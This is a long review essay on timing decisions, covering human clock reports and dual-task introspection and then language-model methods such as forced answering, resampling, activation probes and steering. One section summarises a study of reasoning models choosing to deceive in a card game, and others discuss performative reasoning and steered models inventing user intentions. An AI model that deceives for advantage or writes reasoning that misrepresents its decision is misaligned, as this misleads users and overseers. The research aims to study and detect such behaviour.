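The researchers subtracted each person's non-decision time from every clock report to infer when the decision ended, then selected trials in which it ended near the midpoint of the display. Only 82 trials fell within about 13 ms of the midpoint, and 170 fell within about 27 ms. Motion in the first half had its greatest influence in the set of 170. As they widened the window to include decisions that ended further from the midpoint, the influence of the first half shrank and that of the second half grew.

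Early motion might have mattered more in every trial, regardless of when the decision ended. To check, the researchers compared the 873 trials in which the inferred decision fell within 133 ms of the midpoint with random samples of the same size from the remaining trials. The first half's advantage was reliably larger in the trials near the midpoint (p < 0.007, one-tailed). The evidence is weaker across other window sizes. Of the sizes between 26 and 160 ms, six gave p-values below 0.05 and five gave p-values only below 0.1.

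A mere rating scale is less likely to pass this comparison than the accuracy test, because the comparison uses the report from each trial. It is still a coarse check on timing. A window of 133 ms on either side covers a third of the display, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows little about how precise the inferred times are.

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, ran a more precise version of this test on rats, without any reports. Twelve rats heard clicks from the left and right and turned towards the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded many neurons at once and, in about 35% of trials, could estimate from their firing when the rat had committed to a side. They lined up 9,397 trials at the estimated moment of commitment. Clicks influenced the rat's choice until that moment, when their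 influence dropped abruptly to zero.

When Luo and colleagues aligned the trials to the start of the sound instead, the drop became a smooth curve because the commitment times varied widely. The model they used to find those times assumes that clicks stop affecting the decision once a bound is reached, so the result isn't fully independent of that assumption. Still, it suggests that even in a task with a fixed listening period, there can be a definite moment of decision that varies from trial to trial.

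A person's sense of having decided might still come from a separate process largely unrelated to the decision. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) reports a study of a similar question in two monkeys. The monkeys looked at a neutral target as soon as they had judged the direction of moving dots, and only later looked at a second target to show which direction they had chosen. One accumulation model fitted both the timing of the first eye movement and the accuracy of the second. A model in which the monkeys stopped at a preset deadline fitted much worse. Largely different neurons carried the signals for choice and stopping, but activity related to the choice increasingly predicted later activity related to stopping. The first eye movement also switched off the dots, so it was an action taken during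 the decision rather than a report from memory, such as a clock setting.

### Limits of the dot experiment

The accuracy test cannot validate the absolute time of a decision. If someone set the clock 300 ms later in every trial, the fitted non-decision time would grow by 300 ms and the predicted choices would stay the same. Among the four people whose reports passed the test, non-decision times ranged from 131 to 790 ms. Recordings from monkeys suggest that motion on a screen takes about 200 ms to affect the accumulated evidence, so the person whose non-decision time was 131 ms probably set the clock too early.

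For the person whose fitted lag was 790 ms, the fit implies an average reported decision time of about 1.34 seconds when the dots had no direction, more than half a second after the dots had disappeared. In the model, the decision happened at about 0.55 seconds and the lag was constant. If the model is right, the reports were based on when the decision happened but were consistently late.

That reading depends on the model being roughly right, and a good fit is weak evidence that it is. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated decision makers that did not accumulate evidence. Some waited for a single extreme glimpse of motion and ignored everything else. An accumulation model still fitted their choices well in a task with displays of varying length. But when the researchers tested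 people on a new version of the dot task, designed to separate the strategies, they found that all but one accumulated evidence over a prolonged period.

The problem they raise casts more doubt on the claim about mechanism than on the claim about timing. A person who waits for one extreme glimpse of evidence also stops at a definite moment and ignores what comes later, so their clock setting could be correct even if they had not accumulated any evidence. But the formula linking reported times to accuracy would then be wrong, and its success in four people would be harder to explain.

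Five people is a small sample, and one of them failed. All five were also highly practised at a simple judgement that took under a second. Kang and colleagues say they cannot argue that clock reports are valid in other settings, such as Libet's experiments, though they are inclined to think the reports are valid there if an urge to move amounts to a decision to move. Han and colleagues point to later brain studies that support the general account, including one by Pereira and colleagues in which neurons in the parietal cortex behaved like an accumulator when people detected a faint touch.

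The result is compatible with Miller's more pessimistic conclusion. The accuracy test uses average reports at 11 motion strengths, and averaging cancels most of the random error in individual reports. A person's reports can therefore be unreliable for any single decision and still be informative over hundreds of trials.

### Delays that people fail to notice

Averaging doesn't help if people make the same mistake every time. In *Limits on introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) asked people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken to respond. The estimates closely followed the measured response times when people did one task, but people completely missed a substantial delay when they did two tasks at once.

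In a typical version of the two-task experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key with the left hand to say whether it was high or low. A plus or minus sign appears 50 ms after the tone, and the person uses the right hand to say which sign it was. People can perceive one stimulus while responding to another, but on the standard account they can choose only one response at a time, so the second choice must wait for the first. This makes the second response up to 500 ms slower than when the sign appears more than a second after the tone, but people's estimates of their second response time hardly change.

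The method of reporting might have caused part of this failure to notice the delay. Bryce and Bratzke (2017), in *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, replayed trials to new people who had no tasks to do, with vibrations in place of the original keypresses. These people also missed the delay when they gave their estimates on a scale marked in milliseconds, as in most earlier studies. When they could place a marker for each event on a timeline, they reported 260 ms of a 402 ms delay. But people who performed the tasks themselves and then used the timeline still did not report that their second response had slowed more than their first, so the scale cannot explain the whole failure.

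One explanation is that people cannot become aware of the second stimulus until they have finished choosing a response to the first. Bryce and Bratzke (2021), in *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot*, found evidence against this. People missed the delay in the second task, as usual, in three experiments where a sound came before a visual symbol, but they noticed it in three where the symbol came first. A general block on awareness should not depend on the order of sight and sound, so Bryce and Bratzke suggest that the explanation lies in how memory stores the two kinds of event. In Bratzke and Bryce (2022), *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, people who missed the delay still gave estimates of total trial time that reflected the real changes.

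A missed delay of 400 ms is more damaging than a constant lag of the same size, because the error appears only when the tasks overlap and no single correction removes it. For the same reason, a successful check in one task does not validate reports in another, even from the same person.

### Predictions for any decision maker

Two predictions from the dot experiment also apply to other tasks. Valid timing reports should predict some other behaviour that depends on when the decision was made, and they should predict it better than the same reports do after shuffling. In the dot task, this behaviour was accuracy. Other decisions would need a different measure and a different theory to connect it to decision time, since few resemble a race between two bounds.

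The other prediction is that evidence should affect the answer less if it arrives after the true decision than if it arrives before. The evidence could be clicks played to a rat or a new fact inserted partway through a language model's reasoning. Late evidence can fail to matter for other reasons, for example because the decision maker gives more weight to whatever comes first. It can also matter after a real decision, if it causes a change of mind. The test should therefore compare trials that have the same evidence at the same position but different reported decision times. If the evidence has just as much influence whether the reported decision time is before or after it, the report is not tracking the decision.

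## Cutting reasoning short to find when an answer settles

Kang and colleagues had to infer when people decided from how accurate their answers were, because they couldn't stop someone halfway through a decision, see what the person would answer, then rewind and let them carry on. Researchers can do this with a language model by forced answering. They work on copies of a finished reasoning trace, so the interruption cannot disturb the decision they want to time, as the tones in the human probe studies might have. The interruption may still affect the forced answer.

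Cutting the reasoning short at every sentence gives a measured time that researchers can compare with the model's timing report. If a model reports that it decided around sentence 35 but its answer settled at sentence 22, the signed error is +13 sentences. Much of the work on this method is instead aimed at early exit, which means stopping a model once its answer has settled to avoid generating the remaining text. Early exit also provides a check on the measurement, because stopping a model after its answer has really settled should not reduce accuracy.

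### Forcing an answer after every sentence

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* uses this procedure:

1. Let the model finish its trace, then split the trace into n sentences.
2. Give the model the question with none of the sentences, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace.
3. Each time, add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of an answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
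4. Record the answers as A₀, A₁ and so on up to Aₙ.
5. Find the last place where two neighbouring answers differ.

In symbols, the last switch is

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

and the commitment point is sentence t* + 1, where the lasting answer first appears. If the answer never changes, the paper sets t* to −1, which puts the commitment point at 0, before the first sentence.

Suppose a shorter version of the malaria trace has 12 sentences and gives the forced answers in the second row below.

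| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | B | C | B | B | C | C | C | C | B | C | C |
| After smoothing | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | C | C |

The last switch is from B at sentence 10 to C at sentence 11, so the commitment point is sentence 11. That result depends on a single stray B. Brief reversals like this are common in real traces, so the paper also smooths the answers by accepting a new one only after it has appeared several times in a row. The bottom row requires three in a row, which removes the stray B and moves the commitment point to sentence 8, the third C in a run that began at sentence 6. If the model reported deciding at sentence 8, it would be right by the smoothed measure and three sentences too early by the raw one.

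### How often the answer changes

The paper applied the procedure to four models from the Qwen3 family and to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For multiple-choice questions, it recorded whichever of four options the model gave the highest probability. Search queries rarely match word for word, so two queries counted as the same answer if a separate model rated their meanings as close enough. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, before smoothing:

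| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Average switches per trace | Share of reasoning after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (1,000 questions) | 59% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Mathematics (500) | 19% | 7.2 | 43% |
| Writing a search query (1,000) | 54% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Choosing a tool (1,000) | 98% | 0.2 | 41% |

The last column evidently covers only traces with at least one switch, since in traces without a switch, all of the reasoning came after the answer was in place. Results for the other models were broadly similar. On three harder sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last switch.

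The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550 tokens. The 760-token average also gives tool choice the same weight as the other tasks, although only about 12 of the 1,000 tool-choice traces still contained a switch after smoothing. The basic finding doesn't depend on this average, but I would not use 760 tokens as a typical delay between deciding and answering.

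A forced answer that never changes is also ambiguous, because with four options a blind guess has a one in four chance of matching the answer that the model later works out. If the guess matches and the forced answer never changes, the commitment point is 0, even though the model reached its answer through the reasoning. This may partly explain why multiple-choice answers look so much more settled than mathematical ones, where a lucky guess is rare.

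### How much each sentence adds

Recording only the top answer hides how strongly the model favours it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore tracked confidence as well. They forced an answer after each sentence and took the probability of the most likely first token of that answer, pᵢ. The importance of sentence i is the change in confidence when they add it:

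Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If confidence after successive sentences is 0.31, 0.33, 0.30, 0.86 and 0.88, the fourth sentence adds 0.56 and the others add almost nothing. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. The measure is causal in the sense that the two prompts being compared differ only by that sentence. But it captures only the immediate effect on a forced answer, so it misses the contribution of a sentence that sets up a calculation if the result arrives five sentences later.

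The model can also be highly confident in an answer that it later drops. To separate these cases, the researchers set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it. They count the model as having no guess when its confidence is below the threshold, and check whether the forced answer matches the final one when it is above.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. In 3,119 mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

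Some of this sharpness comes from how the researchers chose traces. They dropped traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The remaining traces therefore all contained a large rise in confidence, though it could have been gradual. The filter also removed many of the traces where the answer might have been fixed from the start, so the boundary positions describe only problems where reasoning helped.

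They also shifted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics problems by up to 5 each, then forced an answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they cut the trace at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, and in 95% when they kept the whole trace and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the second version leaves the model an intact argument for its answer. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text.

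The reasoning often still contains hedging and rechecking after the answer settles, even though confidence in the answer barely changes. Someone who rereads the reasoning to find when the answer settled could therefore easily choose a point that is too late.

### Scoring the permitted answers directly

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid generating an answer at all. They take each permitted answer, such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no", and calculate the probability that the model would write exactly those words next. For a longer answer, this means multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or equivalently adding their logarithms. The finite-answer measure is the difference between the two totals:

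δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose that partway through a trace, "Verdict: yes" has a probability of 0.030 of coming next and "Verdict: no" has a probability of 0.004. Most of the remaining probability belongs to text that isn't a verdict, which the measure ignores. δ is therefore log(0.030 / 0.004), or about 2, and "yes" has 88% of the two verdicts' combined probability. A δ of 0 means the verdicts are equally likely, and a negative δ means "no" is more likely.

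Zhang and colleagues count the answer as stable from the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead, δ has an absolute value of at least 2, and the same answer stays ahead until the verdict appears. In their main experiments, Qwen3-4B filled in short templates for tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers was even. On average, the answer became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. When they raised the threshold from 2 to 8, which requires near certainty, the answer still became stable 14 to 21 tokens before the verdict.

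Part of that lead is built into the template. On the line before the verdict, the model has to write whether the total is even or odd, so a reader can already tell the verdict from that line. The median lead in the standard version was only 10 tokens, and some of those were the fixed words between "even" and "yes". The experiment is better evidence that the measure works than that the model decides early.

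The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In a task that asked which of two sums was larger, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time, but the answer leading just before the verdict was always the one it gave. With more than two options, a single difference isn't enough, so researchers have to choose a rule, such as the leading answer's margin over the runner-up.

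### Holding a prefix fixed and letting the model continue

Researchers can also keep the first part of a trace and let the model finish its reasoning normally. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the software always picks the most likely token, restarting a model anywhere in its own trace reproduces the rest word for word. Every restart then gives the same final answer, even if other tokens were almost as likely. The restarts are informative only if the software picks tokens partly at random.

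Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used this method, called resampling, to find when models became likely to deceive. They put four reasoning models in situations where deception paid but nobody had asked for it. In one, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, and a program checks whether the announcement is false. The estimated chance of deception after sentence k is

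p̂(k) = deceptive continuations from that point / all continuations from that point

They generated 50 continuations from each prefix they tested. If 4 of them are deceptive after sentence 8 and 41 after sentence 9, the estimated probability of deception jumps from 0.08 to 0.82, and sentence 9 looks like the turning point. They required a jump of more than 0.3, which is about three standard errors with samples of this size.

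Many traces had no such jump. Among traces that ended in deception, the share with one ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers may have missed some jumps because, to save computation, they tested only 14 or 15 prefixes per trace and searched where the estimate was changing fastest. In other traces, the chance of deception probably rose gradually, so no single sentence marks the decision. Where there was a jump, it came on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning.

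People could often see the turning point in the text. The majority judgement was "deceptive" in 26% of cases when the passage stopped just before the identified sentence, and in 79% when it included that sentence. A model could therefore correctly tell when it made many of these decisions just by rereading its own trace.

Resampling estimates the answer a trace will probably reach, while forced answering estimates the answer the model would give now. These can differ widely. For example, a model that multiplies reliably will reach 408 for 17 × 24 in almost every continuation, including those that start before it has done any multiplication.

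### Whether forcing creates the answer

A model forced to answer after two sentences of reasoning will give an answer even if it hasn't reached one yet. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their forcing phrase may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) give the clearest evidence for this problem in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They forced answers at regular intervals in traces from two models on mathematics problems and found the first point where three in a row agreed. This happened in 679 of 684 traces, and in half of those it happened within the first tenth of the reasoning. Those early agreed answers were right only 27.5% of the time, against 85.2% at completion. On one problem, a model gave 37 ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46.

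They also forced answers from the same prefixes using two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, and 16% of the time by the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, even a wrong one, both wordings should usually have produced it. Two people then classified 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed but were wrong, and judged that the model had really settled on the wrong answer in only a quarter of them.

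Agreement is therefore a poor rule for early exit. None of the 3,520 versions that Mo and colleagues tried met their preset limits on lost accuracy while saving enough tokens. An existing method called DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, did meet them. At one setting, it saved 28% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.33 percentage points.

This finding doesn't refute the last-switch method, which looks back over a finished trace. When the model switches from 37 to 46, the method correctly places the last switch after the run of 37s. But the finding does show that a stable stretch of forced answers isn't necessarily a decision. Early commitment points are also suspect, since a placeholder can match the final answer by chance.

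Forcing a model to answer early can also make its decision look later than it was. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared forced answers with free continuations from the same prefixes. They tested Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B. They call an answer recoverable at the first checkpoint where at least six of eight free continuations reach the correct answer (seven of eight for models without extended reasoning). By this measure, 52–88% of reasoning tokens came after the answer was recoverable, and the percentages were highest on programming tasks.

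After 10% of the trace, Qwen3-32B's answer was recoverable on 70% of mathematics problems, but forcing produced the correct answer on only 34%. The difference between these two percentages is the detection–extraction gap. On one problem, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50 and stayed 50 through 80% of the trace. Wang and Zhu also calculated the gap using the share of continuations that were correct instead of the share of problems that counted as recoverable, and found that it shrank from 54 percentage points at the 10% mark to about 5 by the 70% mark.

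Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer is present in a model before the model can give it. Their own control makes this hard to accept for the mathematics problems. On a set of solvable problems, the most common answer from eight runs of Qwen3-32B from scratch was right 87.6% of the time, while continuations from the 10% mark were right 89.0% of the time. The opening of the trace added almost nothing, so "recoverable" here mostly means that the model can solve the problem. Accuracy also barely fell when they replaced 30% of the tokens in these openings with random ones. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but it would also happen if the model solved the problem again from the question.

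Some evidence suggests that forced answers aren't arbitrary. Scalena and colleagues compared separate traces of the same mathematics problem and found that most of the confident intermediate answers recurred across them. A forced answer can therefore reflect a real stage in the working, such as a subtotal, without being the answer the model would have settled on.

### Dependence on threshold, wording and task

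The choice of threshold matters most when the answer wavers. With smoothing, the share of Qwen3-4B's mathematical reasoning that came after the last switch rose from 43% to 52%. Using the first crossing of a threshold instead of the last switch is a bigger change, because the model may cross back. On Wang and Zhu's mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's share of correct continuations peaked at 81% halfway through the trace and fell to 68% nine-tenths of the way through. An answer that is recoverable early can be lost later, so the first crossing is not a commitment point.

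The wording of the forcing phrase matters most early in a trace. Wang and Zhu tried five phrases on Qwen3-32B at the 10% mark, and the share of correct answers ranged from 5% to 41%. With GPT-OSS-120B it ranged from 0% to 26%. A gap remained with every phrase, as they stress, but the answer could appear to settle much later with the worst phrase than with the best. The finite-answer measure has the same weakness, since its value depends on which words count as "yes" and "no".

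Differences between tasks are larger still, and many are probably real. Models nearly always kept their first choice of tool but revised most of their mathematical answers. Measures based on a model's internal state are another source of disagreement. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that internal commitment and the answer's explicit appearance in the text coincided on only 61.9% of steps, across nine models and seven benchmarks.

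A timing report can still be clearly wrong. If it places the choice of a tool near the end of the model's reasoning, and every forcing phrase produces that same tool from the first sentence onwards, the report is hard to defend. But if the commitment point ranges from sentence 14 to sentence 25 depending on the forcing phrase and the smoothing rule, forced answering cannot show whether a report of sentence 20 is early, late or correct.

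## Reading an early decision from activations

Forced answering interrupts a model's trace, but researchers with access to its activations can leave the trace alone and train a probe to predict the final answer. This avoids placeholder answers, though an answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it.

### Training a probe and testing it by steering

Suppose a model has written traces for a thousand exam questions. Researchers choose a position, such as the end of the tenth sentence, and a layer, and collect the activations at that spot from every trace. They label each list of numbers with the answer that the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. The probe then learns how much weight to give each number so that the weighted sum separates traces with different answers. For a yes-or-no question, a common version is

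P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum. The researchers test the probe on new questions, then train separate probes at other positions. If accuracy is no better than guessing at sentence 5 but reaches 90% at sentence 10, the answer became readable somewhere between them.

Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" trace higher than a randomly chosen "no" trace, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

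A probe can succeed by picking up information that has no effect on the model's choice. Steering tests for this. Researchers average the activations from the "yes" traces and subtract the average from the "no" traces, which gives a direction, v. They then run the model again while adding a multiple of that direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes towards "no". The direction affects the choice if pushing along it flips answers much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

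An early study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), combined probes with a more targeted intervention, using small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could read the value of B with 99.7% accuracy before the model had written anything. Accuracy for A, which takes two steps, was only 54.7% at that point and passed 90% only once the model was working through the arithmetic in text.

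The researchers then replaced the activations that carried B with activations from a puzzle in which B had a different value. In all 2,000 test puzzles, the model's final answer changed to fit the new value. But when they made the model continue from written working that contained the old value, the replacement had no effect. The early result therefore influenced the answer through the written working, and the model followed the working when the two conflicted.

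### Easy recall and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its trace: a probe, forced answering, and an outside reader. They showed the reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text so far and asked which answer the first model was heading for. They told it not to solve the question itself, and to give no prediction if the text did not lean towards any option.

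The experiments used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, averaged only 32% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, where guessing gives about 25%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to use and combines their activations, and it averaged 88%. When they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, accuracy fell to 28%, so the probe was not working out the answers itself.

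On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the outside reader could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers quantified this contrast by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. If the probe can read the answer from the start, its accuracy stays nearly flat while the outside reader's rises, so the two slopes differ widely.

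| Model and questions | Slope difference, probe and reader | Slope difference, forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on GPQA genuine and the reasoning on MMLU performative, because on MMLU the model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating. The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS. A score near 0 means only that the probe's and the reader's curves rose at the same rate, so the probe could still have been ahead of the reader throughout. Some of the reader's lag on MMLU probably comes from its instructions to prefer no prediction over an early guess.

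The probes were trained on MMLU questions and were less accurate on GPQA (68% for DeepSeek-R1), which could make decisions on the harder GPQA questions look later than they were. Forced answering needs no training and showed the same contrast, so the probes' lower accuracy probably isn't the main explanation for it.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In the full-size DeepSeek-R1, the probe could read the answers to MMLU questions almost immediately. In the smallest model trained on its outputs, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

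The researchers also asked whether phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" mark real changes. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU where the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that, there were 0.020 such reconsiderations per step, against 0.045 in the other traces. The difference supports the idea that many reconsiderations are genuine, but they still occurred at nearly half the rate in traces where the probe showed no change. Nor did they reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's confidence, so a model that dated its decision by its last "wait" would often be wrong. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA.

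### Answers readable before the first sentence

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning began, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five fairly small models without special training in reasoning on four yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone.

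The AUC was at least 0.988 in every model for anachronisms and for judging whether an action is socially acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for the plausibility of statements about sports, and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The lower AUC on that task fits the expectation that an answer is harder to read beforehand if the model has to work it out in text.

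Steering flipped more than half of the answers in many cases, and it always worked better than adding a random vector of the same size. Random vectors also had an effect, especially in the smaller models, where large ones moved error rates towards 50%, as would be expected if they left the model unable to answer yes-or-no questions.

When steering flipped an answer, the written reasoning sometimes supported the new answer and sometimes contradicted it. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, one steered model equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In another trace, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that it was the newest. The second pattern is better evidence that steering acted on the answer itself, because the reasoning didn't support that answer. But a judging model classed 108 of 200 randomly sampled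 traces as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general confusion than either pattern.

Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes found general concepts, such as "implausible", that determine the answer in context, rather than something like "my answer is A". When they converted the probe directions into words, "impossible" appeared among the top results for anachronisms in several models. A model could represent that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is impossible before deciding what to reply.

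They also tried GPT-OSS-20B, which does have reasoning training. Its answer was harder to read from its activations beforehand on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Although the answer was readable there, steering had a negligible effect on it compared with random pushes.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models, though on a different kind of choice. Given a user's request and a list of tools, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B had to decide whether to call one. Across two benchmarks, the AUC for predicting this decision from activations just before the first reasoning token was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was nearly perfect by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from its end more than 80% of the time,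 though a fair number of decisions could still have changed in between.

For steering, they took 100 new examples for each model, benchmark and direction. The paper's summary gives flip rates of 7–79%. At the strongest setting in each case, they were:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
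| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Pushing the activations along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no answers. This control is more convincing than the random pushes in the study by Cox and colleagues.

The trace often justified the flipped decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model raised the same problem, but reasoned that the volume control was the relevant function anyway and set the volume to 100. Two judging models compared steered and unsteered traces and categorized the differences. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and classified 53 of those as inventing facts or user intentions to support the call. Suppressing a call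 more often produced long, hesitant reasoning.

These invented reasons would make poor basis reports, since the experimenters know that the push caused the flip. The reasons may still have contributed, because the push could have made the volume control seem relevant, and reasoning from that could have led to the call.

Neither steering experiment shows when the model decided. Both groups found their direction in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. A model that was undecided until sentence 20 could still have been steered to the other answer, because they were still adding the direction at that point. Kudo and colleagues' replacement of B is better evidence about timing because they changed only activations from the question.

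### The next name and the final answer

A more basic objection is that the probe may detect an answer the model is about to mention rather than one it has settled on. Just before a trace names a candidate answer, the activations must contain the information the model needs to write that name. If a probe finds "malaria" in the activations at sentence 12, the model may only be about to write "malaria could explain the fever, but".

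Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training probes at the same positions to predict two targets: M, the candidate the model names next, and F, its final answer. (They are a different group from the Han and colleagues who reviewed the clock method.) Their main test used the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate in its trace, and only where the right one had not yet appeared. M and F therefore always differ, and a probe that reads upcoming words will do well on M and badly on F.

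The two targets need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing gets F right 1/K of the time. M can't be the final answer in these cases, so a probe that had learned only to rule that candidate out would get M right 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap compares how far each probe beats its own baseline:

emission gap = [accuracy on M − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − 1/K]

K varies between puzzles, so the researchers average the baselines. On DecisionDepth, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, the probe for Qwen3.5-4B read the next mention with an accuracy of .966 (baseline .234) and the final answer with .221 (baseline .186). Subtracting the baselines leaves .732 and .035, a gap of about .70. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was .575.

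The final answer became readable later, but only briefly. Accuracy was .182, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. It reached .857 one token before and fell to .389 two tokens after. A researcher who tested only the token just before the answer would have seen what looked like a clear decision.

Han and colleagues checked whether the probe could have detected an early answer. They added a signal for the right candidate to the activations, and at a tenth of full strength the probe's accuracy on F rose to .317. So the probe could detect at least some final answers, though it could have missed one that the model encoded in another way. The model may also have rarely settled on an answer early. A probe at the end of the question, before any reasoning, did no better than chance, and neither did Llama when it had to answer without reasoning. Models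 seem to need the written steps for these puzzles, so an early decision would be surprising.

The order reversed in a second experiment, with rules they had fixed in advance. This time Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, and an attention probe used the whole trace so far, as in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested positions where the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer. In the middle-to-late layer they examined, the probe beat its baseline by .230 when predicting the next option mentioned and by .628 when predicting the final answer.

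Further checks, added afterwards, suggest that this probe was following the model's answer. It still beat its baseline by .402 before the trace had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. A probe that had only learned to recognise correct answers would have predicted the correct one more often.

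The two experiments differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. An attempt to separate these factors failed because the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. The choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation, because results for Qwen3.5-4B favoured the next mention on the puzzles but favoured the final answer in one of the two layers tested in an exploratory run on MMLU.

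They drew no conclusion about decisions from their steering experiment because the method failed a check. When they pushed the activations towards another candidate at the place where the model writes its answer, the answer changed in 0 of 400 cases. The failure of steering to change the answer at earlier points is therefore not evidence about when the model decided.

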